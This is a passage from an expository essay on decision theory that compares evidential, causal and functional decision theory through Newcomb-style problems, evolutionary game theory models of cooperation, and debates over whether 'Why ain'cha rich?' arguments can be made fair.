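A theory doesn't have to refer to algorithms to recommend leaving the $1,000. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, starts from cases in which people who can't bind themselves to a plan make a series of individually sensible choices that end in disaster. Some philosophers had argued that such cases don't count against a decision rule if its followers would avoid the disaster whenever they could bind themselves. Meacham rejects this defence. His alternative, cohesive decision theory, tells a person to find the complete plan that looks best according to her initial beliefs, before she has learned anything about her situation, and then follow it.

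In the transparent problem, the best plan is to leave the $1,000 if the large box is full, provided that the agent's initial beliefs treat the prediction as linked to her plan. The theory has two versions because evidentialists and causalists calculate a plan's value differently. It doesn't need an account of when two processes compute the same function, but it does need one of which initial beliefs to use. The bomb objection also applies, since a plan that was best before she knew anything may require an act that she now knows will kill her.

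MacAskill prefers to separate the questions about rules and acts. Under his proposal, global causal decision theory, we evaluate acts, rules and characters each directly by their expected effects. The best sort of person to be may then be one who cooperates in Prisoner's Dilemmas, even though defecting is the best act in a particular one. Parfit treats self-interest in the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that a correct theory should recommend its own use, whereas CDT can recommend that people stop following it. But Kagan's point about Gauthier applies here too. A theory can be right about which acts are best even if believing it has bad effects.

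Knowing which disposition is best doesn't give a person that disposition. A hitchhiker who is convinced that paying would be irrational must still become someone who will pay, and do so before the driver judges her honesty. Parfit mentions drugs and hypnosis as possible methods. Schwarz suggests the less drastic method of changing what people want. He says that if he were designing a successful agent for a world like ours, he would make it follow CDT and care about what happens to others. A hitchhiker who cared enough about the driver would want to pay him when they arrived, and she could truthfully tell him so in the desert.

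## Which decision rules does natural selection favour?

Natural selection favours inherited behaviours whose carriers leave more offspring, on average, than other members of the population, even if some carriers would have done better by acting differently. Birch's review *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha* describes a Brazilian ant, *Forelius pusillus*, some of whose workers seal the nest from the outside each evening. Going inside with the others would be better for these workers' own survival, since they die in the cold, but sealing the nest makes their sisters more likely to survive.

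Evolutionary game theory models such cases. Individuals inherit strategies, meet in pairs to play a game, and reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, which represent fitness. An equation called the replicator dynamics gives each strategy's share of the next generation:

new share = old share × (strategy's average fitness ÷ population's average fitness)

Strategies with above-average fitness therefore spread, and the rest decline. *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms, 1994) applied this to a Prisoner's Dilemma with the following payoffs.

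| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.9 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.6 |

Suppose that half the population cooperates and that individuals meet at random. Cooperators average 0.45, defectors average 0.80, and the whole population averages 0.625. The cooperators' share falls from 50% to 36% in one generation and keeps falling towards zero.

An imposed-rule comparison would favour cooperation, since everyone would get 0.9 if all cooperated and 0.6 if all defected. But selection works like an observed comparison repeated every generation, because it depends on how well the actual carriers of each strategy do.

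### A partner who chooses as you do

Skyrms also considers how a person should reason in this game. His players are Max and Moritz, two boys from a nineteenth-century German children's story. Max thinks Moritz is so like him that there is a 90% chance they will make the same choice. The evidential calculation favours cooperating:

V(cooperate) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81

V(defect) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64

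Under CDT, Max should use the same probabilities for both acts. If he thinks Moritz is equally likely to cooperate or defect, then:

U(cooperate) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45

U(defect) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80

Defecting comes out ahead whatever fixed probability he uses, by between 0.1 and 0.6. Moritz has taken the place of Newcomb's predictor.

Now replace Max's beliefs with facts about who meets whom. In many species individuals don't pair at random, because relatives live together or because cooperators recognise one another. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 cooperators have cooperating partners. Their average fitness is then 0.81, the same as in Max's evidential calculation. In general, the fitness W of a strategy B is a sum over the strategies A that a partner might have:

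W(B) = Σ Pr(partner plays A given that one plays B) × payoff of B against A

This is the EDT formula, with the partner's strategy as the state of the world. It applies because cooperators' average payoff depends on the partners they actually have, and these may differ from defectors' partners. It doesn't matter whether an individual's strategy causes its partner's behaviour. If pairing is random, everyone has the same chance of meeting a cooperator, so the formula uses the same weights for every strategy, as CDT does for every act.

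Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, uses the same formula to derive Hamilton's rule, the biologist W. D. Hamilton's condition for the evolution of altruism. Suppose that cooperating costs an individual c and gives its partner b, whatever the partner does. Cooperation spreads if

R × b > c, where R = Pr(partner cooperates given that one cooperates) − Pr(partner cooperates given that one defects)

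When pairing is random, R is zero and cooperation can't spread. When R is one half, a typical value for full siblings, cooperation spreads if the benefit is more than twice the cost. An evidentialist whose probabilities matched the pairing frequencies would cooperate under the same condition, while a causalist who cared only about her own payoff would never cooperate.

### Three ways of meeting

How far cooperation spreads depends on what produces the correlation. If individuals only meet their own kind, cooperators always get 0.9 and defectors always get 0.6, so cooperation takes over in any mixed population. Starting from 1%, cooperators would be the majority after 12 generations. Skyrms proves more generally that, under perfect correlation, selection must favour a strategy that does better against itself than any rival does against itself, even if another strategy dominates it.

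His second model has a detection mechanism. Individuals first meet at random, and two cooperators who meet recognise each other and play together. Everyone else goes back into a pool and has to play whomever they meet next. If p is the share of cooperators in the population, the fitnesses are:

W(cooperate) = 1.8p ÷ (1 + p)

W(defect) = (0.6 + p) ÷ (1 + p)

These are equal when p is 0.75.

| Cooperators in the population | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average |
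|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.741 | 0.765 |
| 75% | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| 80% | 0.800 | 0.778 |

Cooperation takes over if it starts above 75% and disappears if it starts below that. When cooperators are rare, they seldom find each other in the first round, and most of them end up in a pool full of defectors. Recognition can therefore preserve cooperation once it is common, but it doesn't explain how cooperation became common.

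The third model offers one possible explanation. Individuals live in a row and play against their neighbours. An isolated cooperator gets nothing from either neighbour and dies out, but a group of four can grow. The two cooperators in the middle average 0.9 per game, while a defector at the edge of the group averages 0.8. The two outer cooperators average only 0.45, but they shield the inner ones from defectors.

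### Correlations that last and correlations that fade

If selection works by observed comparison, it should favour giving up gum in Yudkowsky's story about throat abscesses, and at first it does. Suppose that, in the example's population of 2,000, the abscesses kill people before they have children, and each child inherits both the gene and the chewing habit, or their absence, from one parent. Then 19.1% of chewers survive, compared with 80.2% of abstainers, so the share of chewers falls from 50% to 19% in one generation. After three generations it is 11%.

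By then almost nobody carries the gene, so the main remaining difference in survival between chewers and abstainers is the effect of the gum itself. Among non-carriers, 92% of chewers survive, compared with 89% of abstainers. Selection first reduced chewing because of the gene, but now slowly increases it because of the gum. Chewers become a majority after 67 generations and eventually take over.

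Cooperation in Skyrms's models doesn't lose its advantage in this way, because the pairing process recreates the correlation in every generation. Under perfect correlation, a defector's descendants will meet defectors as long as that process continues. So selection doesn't favour every act that would be good news. An act that is only a sign of a good outcome keeps its advantage if something maintains the link, but the link between gum and the gene breaks down as the carriers die.

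### Should Max cooperate?

Skyrms, an early defender of CDT, doesn't infer from these results that Max should cooperate. In the later paper, he writes that in evolutionary game theory "the real players are the strategies". Strategies persist while individuals come and go, and a strategy's fitness is an average over everyone who has it. Max isn't choosing what everyone like him will do or whom he will meet. Even under perfect correlation, a cooperator who already had a partner would gain 0.1 by defecting, and a defector who switched to cooperating would get nothing instead of 0.6. Whether their descendants would do better or worse by inheriting the new strategy is a separate question.

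Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* gave EDT its standard form, later added a requirement that leads Max to defect. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best assuming one has made a final decision to do it. If Max has decided to cooperate, he thinks there is a 90% chance that Moritz will cooperate, and this probability stays the same if Max imagines failing to carry out his decision. Cooperating is then worth 0.81 and defecting 0.96, so cooperating is not ratifiable. If Max has decided to defect, the chance falls to 10%. Cooperating is then worth 0.09 and defecting 0.64, so defecting is ratifiable.

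Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a few mutants with a different strategy can't spread once almost everyone has it. Skyrms argues that a variant of Jeffrey's ratifiability test is the right way to extend evolutionary stability to correlated pairing. In this variant, a strategy is judged by how well it does when it is nearly universal, given the partners its carriers would then have. Cooperation passes this test under perfect correlation, although it fails Jeffrey's test for Max. The results differ because a person who has made a decision can hold her partner's choice fixed while she reconsiders, whereas a mutant defector will meet other defectors.

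### Organisms as choosers

Biologists often predict how a trait will evolve by imagining that the organism chooses it. The philosopher Elliott Sober called this the heuristic of personification. According to this heuristic, selection will favour a trait if and only if a rational individual trying to maximize its fitness would choose it over the alternatives (Okasha and Martens, 2016, *Hamilton’s Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*).

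In 1998 Sober argued that the heuristic fails for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A rational player defects because defection is dominant, but cooperation can evolve if cooperators are sufficiently more likely than defectors to have cooperating partners. Selection and deliberation therefore favour different acts, except in special cases such as random pairing, where both favour defection.

Sober's argument assumes that dominance reasoning is correct, but he noted that some versions of decision theory reject it, as discussions of Newcomb's problem show. He therefore concluded only that, if a rational player must follow the dominance principle, the heuristic gives the wrong prediction.

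In 2011 the philosopher Johannes Martens argued that the heuristic of imagining organisms as rational choosers works in the cases where cooperation can evolve, provided that the imagined chooser is an evidentialist who uses Jeffrey's formula. She treats her own choice as evidence about her partner's, and she cooperates exactly when cooperators have the higher average fitness.

This is a good answer to Sober, but it gives little support to EDT as advice for people. The evidentialist's calculation matches average fitness because both use the same formula with the same numbers. A causalist can accept that an imaginary evidentialist is a useful device for predicting evolution and still think that a real person in Max's position should defect. Max would also need a reason to think the pairing frequencies apply to someone deliberating about the game, just as the gum chooser needed a reason to apply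 other people's death rates to herself.

Another way to make the heuristic work is to change what the imaginary organism wants. Okasha and Martens let each player care about her partner's payoff as well as her own, with the partner's payoff weighted by their relatedness, r (the R in Hamilton's rule). Suppose that cooperating lowers her own payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 3, and that r is one half. She then values her partner's gain at 1.5, which outweighs her loss of 1 whatever the partner does. Cooperating is now the dominant act, and a causalist would choose it. So the evolution of cooperation is no evidence that selection produces evidentialists, since causalists who care about their relatives would also cooperate.

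This second method is reliable only when payoffs are additive, meaning that the effect of helping doesn't depend on what the partner does. Skyrms describes a game between clones in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 while the cooperator gets 1. Clones have a relatedness of 1, so each player adds her partner's whole payoff to her own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 6 and defecting is worth 8, which suggests that defectors could invade a population of cooperators. But clones only meet their own type, so cooperators always get 3 and defectors always get 2, and selection favours cooperation.

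A formula that the biologist Alan Grafen proposed in 1979 avoids this mistake. The player gives weight r to the payoff she would get if her partner made the same choice, and weight 1 − r to her payoff given the partner's actual choice. For clones r is 1, so she compares 3 for cooperating with 2 for defecting, and cooperates. But the formula works by putting the correlation back into the calculation, in the player's goals instead of her probabilities.

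Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, doubts that there is any one quantity that organisms generally behave as if they were maximizing. He argues that what they seem to maximize changes with the kind of interaction. The analogy doesn't require organisms to have elaborate mental abilities, only to act as if they were trying to maximize something.

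### When selection favours a worse gamble

In some cases selection favours choices that neither EDT nor CDT recommends. Birch discusses an example from the economist Arthur Robson in which organisms inherit a preference for one of two gambles. Gamble A gives either 1 or 9 offspring with equal probability, and gamble B gives either 1 or 8. Anyone who wants more offspring should choose A, which has an expected value of 5, compared with 4.5 for B.

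Now suppose that a single coin toss, such as whether the winter is harsh, decides the result for every organism that takes A, whereas each organism that takes B gets its own toss. In a large population, the B-types average about 4.5 offspring every generation, while the A-types average 9 in good generations and 1 in bad ones. Over one good and one bad generation, the A-types multiply by 9 × 1 = 9 and the B-types by 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. So the B-types take over, even though each of them had the worse gamble.

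Selection over many generations depends on compound growth, so one bad generation can cancel the gains from a good one. Birch describes this as a conflict of interest between the organism and the gene. Apart from any concern it has for its relatives, an organism with one life loses nothing if they all have a bad year when it does, but a gene they all share loses a great deal.

### Evolving the theories themselves

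In all these models, natural selection favours ways of acting, not decision theories. A cooperator in Skyrms's population doesn't calculate anything, and would behave the same way if it had inherited a reflex. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* makes this explicit for more flexible organisms, which inherit a policy for responding to signals from their environment. The policy that leads to the most offspring on average responds to each signal with the act that has the highest expected number of offspring given that signal. An organism with this policy behaves as if it updated its beliefs and maximized expected utility, even if it has no beliefs.

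Behaviour is also a poor guide to the decision rule behind it, because selection can change what organisms believe. Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014), in *Evolving useful delusions*, simulated agents that played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a network and could evolve false beliefs about its payoffs. The agents evolved misperceptions that helped them cooperate. They acted rationally given their beliefs, so someone who saw only their choices might wrongly conclude that they had rejected dominance reasoning.

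In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) makes decision theories compete directly and argues that FDT performs well both in standard games and in problems like Newcomb's. One of the games is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 1. Followers of FDT cooperate with players they know to be using the same decision procedure, because changing the procedure's output would change both choices. They defect against followers of CDT, who always defect.

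FDT could spread in such a game. Suppose everyone follows either FDT or CDT, players meet at random, and they can tell which theory their partner follows. If a share f of players follow FDT, they average 7f + 4(1 − f) = 4 + 3f, while CDT's followers always get 4. FDT therefore has the advantage from any starting share, even without correlated pairing. EDT would do equally well against CDT here, because its followers would also cooperate with their copies.

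The advantage depends on players recognising each other's theories correctly. A mutant that looked exactly like a follower of FDT but always defected would get 10 whenever it met a real follower, who would get 1, and it would spread at FDT's expense. The cooperators in Skyrms's detection model would be vulnerable to the same kind of mimic. If followers of a decision theory earn more because others can recognise them, they will keep that advantage only if the signs of following the theory are hard to fake.

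## Can the comparison be made fair by giving everyone equal opportunities?

In Topper's game, followers of FDT do well because their partners recognise them and cooperate, just as one-boxers do well because the predictor recognised them and filled their boxes. To judge people's choices by their winnings, we would have to separate what they gained by choosing well from what others gave them for being a certain type of person. To do this, Wells proposes treating riches as a sign of rationality only when everyone had an equal opportunity to win them.

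Wells uses "opportunities" to mean the facts about how a person's winnings depend on her acts, which Lewis called dependency hypotheses. People who choose differently have equal opportunities if they face each set of facts equally often. One-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem have unequal opportunities. If the predictor is 90% reliable, the opaque box is full for 90% of one-boxers but only 10% of two-boxers.

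### A box filled by a coin

A problem that Wells calls Coin Toss meets the condition. A distributor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he puts a cheque for $6,000 in a box, and if it lands tails, he puts in an invoice for $4,000. A person can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and either way she gets the cheque or has to pay the invoice. Her average returns are:

Taking it for free: 0.5 × $6,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = $1,000

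Paying for it: 0.5 × $3,000 − 0.5 × $7,000 = −$2,000

Someone who pays for the box every month will get steadily poorer, while a neighbour who takes it for free will get steadily richer. The coin gives them the same number of cheques, so luck and favouritism can't explain the gap, and the best explanation is that one of them chooses badly.

EDT and CDT both recommend taking the box for free, so Coin Toss can't help decide between them. Wells therefore looks for a case with equal opportunities in which the two rules disagree. He begins with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which people may look inside the opaque box before choosing, but must pay a fee not to look. An evidentialist would take both boxes if she looked and only one if she didn't, so with a 90% reliable predictor she should pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking.

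This is strange advice, but it doesn't make evidentialists poorer than causalists, who look, take both boxes and usually get only $1,000. People who look and still take one box are richer than either group, although their choice is irrational according to both EDT and CDT. Wells draws no conclusion about rationality from any of these differences in wealth, because the predictor still gives some groups better boxes than others.

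### The coin, the prediction and the light

In the case Wells settles on, Newcomb Coin Toss, the predictor has no influence over what is in the box. It works as follows:

1. The distributor tosses a fair coin and puts the cheque or the invoice in the box, as before.
2. A predictor forecasts whether the person will pay for the box or take it for free.
3. The predictor sets a light. He turns it on if the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free. He turns it off if the box holds the invoice and he expects her to pay. Otherwise, he tosses a coin to decide.
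4. The person either looks at the light, which costs nothing, or pays a $2,000 fee to choose without looking.
5. She takes the box for free or pays $3,000 for it.

To see what the light does, imagine 1,200 people look at it and then pay for the box, and another 1,200 look at it and then take the box for free. Suppose the predictor is always right.

| | People who pay $3,000 | People who take it for free |
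|---|---|---|
| Light on | 300 cheques, no invoices | 600 cheques, 300 invoices |
| Average when the light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | 300 cheques, 600 invoices | No cheques, 300 invoices |
| Average when the light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Average overall | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

Wells follows two people through the problem, an evidentialist called Eva and a causalist called Casey. If Eva sees the light on, paying for the box would be a sign that it certainly holds the cheque, while taking it for free would leave a one in three chance that it holds the invoice. She compares $3,000 with $2,667 and pays. If she sees the light off, she compares a loss of $3,667 with a loss of $4,000 and pays again.

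Before she looks, though, her choice is no evidence about the coin, so she uses the overall averages and hopes she will take the box for free. This is Simpson's paradox again, as in the chewing gum case, because paying looks better whether the light is on or off but worse overall. The cause is different. The gene affects both chewing and the abscesses, whereas the light depends on both the prediction and the contents of the box. The prediction and the contents are independent, but someone who knows whether the light is on can treat one as a clue to the other.

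Eva can foresee all of this. She knows that if she looks, she will pay for the box, whatever the light shows, and that if she doesn't look, she will take it for free. Her two options at the fee stage are therefore worth:

V(look) = 0.5 × $3,000 − 0.5 × $7,000 = −$2,000

V(pay the fee) = 0.5 × $4,000 − 0.5 × $6,000 = −$1,000

Under EDT, she should pay the $2,000 fee to stop herself from wasting $3,000. She would pay any fee below $3,000 for the same reason.

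Casey has no such problem. Paying for the box would leave her exactly $3,000 poorer than taking it for free, whatever the light shows, so she looks and takes it for free. If the two women play every month, each finds the cheque half the time, but Casey gains an average of $1,000 and Eva loses an average of $1,000. Wells concludes that Eva is poorer because following EDT leads her to choose badly, and that this is a sound "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against EDT.

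The observed comparison and the imposed-rule comparison agree here, because the coin toss doesn't depend on anyone's type. If someone made Eva follow CDT, she would earn as much as Casey. Nobody pre-rewards any act in Newcomb Coin Toss, so the result also doesn't contradict Lewis's finding that an evidentialist can never expect, when choosing, that the irrational act will be the richly pre-rewarded one.

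The case needs an extremely accurate predictor. Wells shows that EDT still recommends paying for the box after looking if the predictor is right 99% of the time. But if the predictor's accuracy falls below about 96.8%, EDT recommends taking the box for free whether the light is on or off, and Eva has no reason to pay the fee. In Newcomb's problem, an accuracy of 50.05% is enough for the two rules to recommend different choices. Neal's statistical predictor could beat that threshold, but would usually fall well short of 96.8%.

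### Would it help if Eva could bind herself?

An evidentialist might say that the fault lies in Eva's inability to commit herself in advance, not in EDT. If she could leave written instructions with a proxy, she would have the proxy skip the fee and take the box for free, and she would then earn as much as Casey.

Wells answers that Casey can't bind herself either, and a limitation they share can't explain why one of them is poorer than the other. Casey doesn't need to bind herself, because after looking she will do what she hoped to do before she looked.

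He adds that, according to EDT, Eva should make herself follow CDT in this problem if she could. Causalists can be in a similar position before Newcomb's predictor examines them, but they would adopt a different rule to influence what he puts in the box. Eva can't influence what is in her box. She wants a different rule only because she knows what she would do under EDT, even though she expects to stay rational, forget nothing and keep the same values.

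### Do Eva and Casey face the same problem?

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described any decision problem in which evidentialists end up poorer than causalists despite having the same opportunities. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, explains the main objection. When the two women decide whether to pay the fee, Eva knows she will use EDT later and Casey knows she will use CDT. They therefore have different evidence about what will happen if they look at the light, so their decisions are not directly comparable.

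The difference does explain their choices. As Weatherson notes, a causalist would also pay the fee if she thought she was about to become an evidentialist, because she would expect to lose $2,000 by looking and $1,000 by paying. By the same reasoning, an evidentialist who expected to use CDT after seeing the light would look for free.

Ahmed also argues that Wells's example can give rise to four different decision problems, and that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each, though they typically have better opportunities too. The choice people make after seeing the light is an example. When the light is on, those who pay for the box average $333 more than those who take it for free, but all of those who pay have the cheque, compared with two thirds of those who don't. Opportunities are equal across everyone who plays, but not among people who have seen the same light. An evidentialist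 who thinks that people face the same choice only if they have the same evidence will compare people within one of these groups, where EDT's followers do better.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, reject EDT but side with Ahmed on this point. They think Eva and Casey face different decision problems because the two have different expectations about what they will do.

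Weatherson replies that this standard would also rule out the original "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. In Newcomb's problem, a causalist expects to take both boxes and so thinks the opaque one is probably empty, while an evidentialist expects to take only that one and thinks it is probably full. If different beliefs about one's own choices make a comparison unfair, comparing one-boxers with two-boxers is unfair too. Weatherson doesn't offer this as an argument for CDT, and he thinks comparisons of wealth can't settle which rule is right. To avoid Ahmed's complaint, he describes a signalling game in which evidentialists earn less than some causalists, although all of them have the same beliefs when they choose differently.

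An evidentialist can still reply that the two cases differ. In Newcomb's problem, Eva and Casey agree about how likely the box is to be full given each act, and disagree only about which act they will perform. At the fee stage of Wells's problem, they disagree about what will happen given that they look. EDT uses only probabilities conditional on acts, so looking is worth less to Eva than to Casey.

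This seems to be the best defence of Ahmed's position, but it counts two people as facing the same choice when they agree on the probabilities that EDT uses. A causalist has no reason to accept that definition. It also doesn't make Eva's behaviour seem much more sensible, since the evidence that sets her apart from Casey is that she will soon follow EDT.

### Paying for a red light

Isaacs and Levinstein prefer a case in which the chooser doesn't have to anticipate reasoning differently later. Kidnappers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will free their captive, John, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he learns the result, John sees a light flash red or green in each of two rounds, and he forgets the first round before the second begins. The light flashes red with probability 0.9 if he is going to be tortured and 0.1 if he isn't. Whenever he sees red, he can pay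 $1 to make any later flash red too. He is certain that he always makes the same decision when he sees red.

John now sees a red flash. If he is someone who doesn't pay, the probability that he will be tortured is 0.9. If he is someone who pays, he may have caused the flash in the previous round, so the flash is a less reliable sign of torture. In one version of the case, in which the two flashes also differ in brightness, the probability is then about 0.87. Under EDT, he should therefore pay. Under CDT and FDT, he should keep his dollar, because paying has no effect on the coin.

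People who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, and end up a little poorer. An evidentialist could point out that those who pay suffer less torture per red flash. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that this is only because payers produce extra red flashes. The case meets Wells's condition, since a coin toss determines everyone's fate. It also doesn't depend on any difference in what evidentialists and causalists expect to do after paying, which makes it a stronger objection to EDT than Newcomb Coin Toss. However, John's memory loss makes it no less artificial.

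### Sharing a long run

Wells equalises opportunities by having a coin toss decide whether the box is filled. That isn't possible in Newcomb's problem, where the contents depend on the prediction. In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe, the two-boxer, tries another way to make the comparison fair. She agrees with Erica, the one-boxer, that we should consider how people would do if they made the same choice many times. But Erica's long run contains far more full boxes than Chloe's, so Chloe wants to know how each of them would do in the same long run.

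Chloe first suggests that a person's choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more in the long run she should expect given her choice. In any given long run of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing earns $1,000 more per round than one-boxing, so two-boxing passes this test and one-boxing fails.

Erica objects that in some games every choice fails Chloe's test. She reminds Chloe of one in which they had to open either a black door or a white door. The predictor, who was right 80% of the time, had put $100 behind whichever door he expected them not to open. Someone who always opens the same door, whichever door that is, finds the money 20% of the time and averages $20. In those same games, the other door would have averaged $80. Both choices are therefore irrational by Chloe's test, and the player has no other option.

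Chloe then proposes to judge strategies, which can assign a probability to each act. If she opens each door half the time, the money will be behind each door half the time. She calculates that any strategy would average $50 over a long run like that, so no other strategy could do better than hers.

Erica finds a mistake in this calculation. The predictor forecasts which door Chloe will open, even when her choice feels random to her. So when the money is behind the black door, she opens that door only 20% of the time, and she still averages $20. A person who always opened the black door in Chloe's long run would average $50, but the predictor would be right about that person only half the time, so Chloe would be comparing a predictable person with an unpredictable one.

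The same difficulty affects any attempt to put people who choose differently in a single long run. If the predictor's accuracy is fixed, how often he makes each prediction depends on how often the person performs each act. At 80% accuracy, he can leave the money behind each door equally often only for someone who opens each door equally often. Likewise, if Newcomb's predictor is 90% reliable, a one-boxer will face mostly full boxes and a two-boxer mostly empty ones. If both face the same mixture of boxes, he cannot be 90% reliable about each of them.

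### Pretending to be unpredictable

If Chloe's rivals have to be unpredictable in her long run, she could make the comparison fair by treating herself as unpredictable too. She would still assume that the money is behind each door half the time, but ignore the correlation between its location and the door she opens. Every strategy would then average $50, including opening each door half the time, and that strategy would no longer count as irrational.

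Erica tests this idea with another game, in which they had to take one of two envelopes, X or Y. Envelope Y always contained $20. Envelope X contained $100 if the predictor expected them to take Y, and nothing if he expected them to take X. The predictor was right 90% of the time.

Chloe can't settle on either envelope by ordinary causal reasoning. If she is sure that she will take X, it has only a 10% chance of containing the $100, so Y looks better. If she is sure that she will take Y, X has a 90% chance of containing the $100, so X looks better. The envelopes look equally good when the chance is 20%, which happens when she takes X seven times out of eight:

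7/8 × 0.1 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.2

If her choices were unpredictable, every strategy would average $20 in this long run, so Chloe's would be as good as any. But her choices are predictable. When she takes X, she finds the $100 only one time in ten, so her actual average is:

7/8 × $10 + 1/8 × $20 = $11.25

Erica takes Y every time and gets $20. Chloe could have done the same, so she can't truthfully say that she did as well as anyone could have in the long run she faced. Her strategy would have been as good as any only for someone the predictor couldn't predict. She knows the predictor can predict her, so it is hard to see why an unpredictable person's winnings should guide her choice.

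### Wealth held and wealth created

Chloe now gives up on finding a shared long run. She accepts that each person should be judged in the long run that goes with her own choice, but she no longer looks at how much money the person ends up with. What matters is how much her choice added. In the sum below, A is the act she chooses, B is the alternative, and K ranges over the states that she can't influence:

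Amount earned by A = Σ Pr(K given A) × [u(A, K) − u(B, K)]

This is the average return of A minus what B would have returned in the same long run. Like EDT, the formula weights the states by how likely they are given the act, but it compares the two acts within each state, as a causalist would. An act is irrational if the alternative earns more, or loses less, in its own long run. Gallow limits this version to choices between two acts, since three or more introduce further complications.

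| Choice | Average return | What the alternative would have returned | Amount earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Black door | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
| White door | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing loses $1,000 and two-boxing earns $1,000, so two-boxing is rational even though two-boxers end up much poorer. In the door game, each choice loses $60. Chloe doesn't count an unavoidable loss as irrational, so either door is permissible. This solves the problem that defeated her first suggestion.

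Her distinction is familiar outside decision theory. If someone inherited most of his money, we judge whether he is a wise investor by what he did with it, not by how rich he is. Schwarz similarly points out that people who fly first class are richer than people who fly economy, but that this is no reason to buy a first-class ticket.

Erica asks why they shouldn't just measure how much each person's fortune grew. Hers grew by $1 million when she opened the box. Chloe answers with a version of the game in which the predictor pays the million, if there is one, into the player's bank account the day before she chooses. A one-boxer's fortune wouldn't grow when she left the $1,000 behind, while a two-boxer's would grow by $1,000. The date of the payment shouldn't affect who chose well, so Chloe compares what a person has with what she would have had if she had chosen differently. That comparison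 gives the same result in both versions.

The measure also favours chewing gum, which is the sensible result. In the example with 2,000 people, chewing saved about 9 lives per 100 chewers, and abstaining caused about 4 extra deaths per 100 abstainers. More generally, the measure always favours an act that is better than its alternative in every state, because every difference in the sum is then positive.

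### An average of $10 or a certain $20?

The measure gives a surprising result in the envelope game, which has no dominant act. Taking X loses only $10, because people who take it average $10 and could have had $20. Taking Y loses $70, because people who take it get $20 and could have averaged $90. By this measure, Chloe must therefore take X, giving up a certain $20 for an envelope that is empty nine times out of ten for people who choose it.

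Erica thinks this is silly. She has $20 after every round and Chloe has an average of $10, so Chloe still hasn't answered the original question of why she isn't rich. Chloe replies that the question assumes rational people end up with more money. She thinks rationality can be punished and irrationality rewarded, and that a choice should be judged by the wealth it creates. On average, Erica had $90 available in envelope X and took $20, whereas Chloe never had more than $20 available on average. Chloe therefore asks why Erica lost so much money if she is so smart.

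Erica's complaint is stronger when the predictor is more reliable. If his accuracy is R, taking X loses 100R − 80 dollars and taking Y loses 100R − 20. Taking Y always loses $60 more, so Chloe's advice stays the same however accurate he is. With a perfect predictor, everyone who takes X finds it empty and everyone who takes Y gets $20, yet X still does better on the measure. Someone who followed it would knowingly choose an empty envelope over $20, and she couldn't say, as a two-boxer can, that the other act would have left her poorer.

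Chloe can only say that taking Y would have wasted a larger sum. But a person who knows the predictor is perfect can never collect that sum, since the $100 is in X only for people who won't take X. Most readers will probably side with Erica about this game, including many who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Erica and Chloe also disagree about whether Erica deserves credit for the money available to her. Erica says she gave up $1,000 per round in Newcomb's problem to have a long run full of millions. Chloe points out that one round's choice doesn't affect the next round's prediction, so the predictor could have made all his predictions before the first round. The millions were already there before Erica left any money behind. Erica agrees that she didn't cause them to be there, but says that leaving the $1,000 was evidence that they were, and that this is enough for her to take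 credit for them. Chloe rejects this, and the dialogue ends with neither persuaded. Bales identified the same disagreement about what it means for a choice to make a difference.

An imposed-rule comparison gives a more definite answer about the envelopes, but the answer depends on the predictor's method. If he can detect an imposed rule with 90% accuracy, people average $10 when everyone has to take X and $20 when everyone has to take Y. Suppose instead that he reads a gene, and expects the half of the population who carry it to take Y. If everyone has to take X, the carriers find $100 and the rest find nothing, for an average of $50. If everyone has to take Y, they all get $20. Chloe's measure recommends X in both cases, but X is the better policy only in the second, by $30 a person.

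## Does any decision rule win every comparison?

On average, one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, but Casey, the causalist, ends up richer than Eva, the evidentialist, in Newcomb Coin Toss. Average returns could still rank decision rules overall if one rule did at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, argues that no rule can, because the same method can produce a counterexample to any rule.

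### A problem for every rule

A person sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box, and may take only one. Before filling the boxes, an experimenter worked out what the rule, X, recommends in this problem. He left the opaque box empty if X permits taking it, and put $2,000 in it if X doesn't. The person knows this.

| What X permits | A follower of X gets | A follower of some rival rule gets |
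|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

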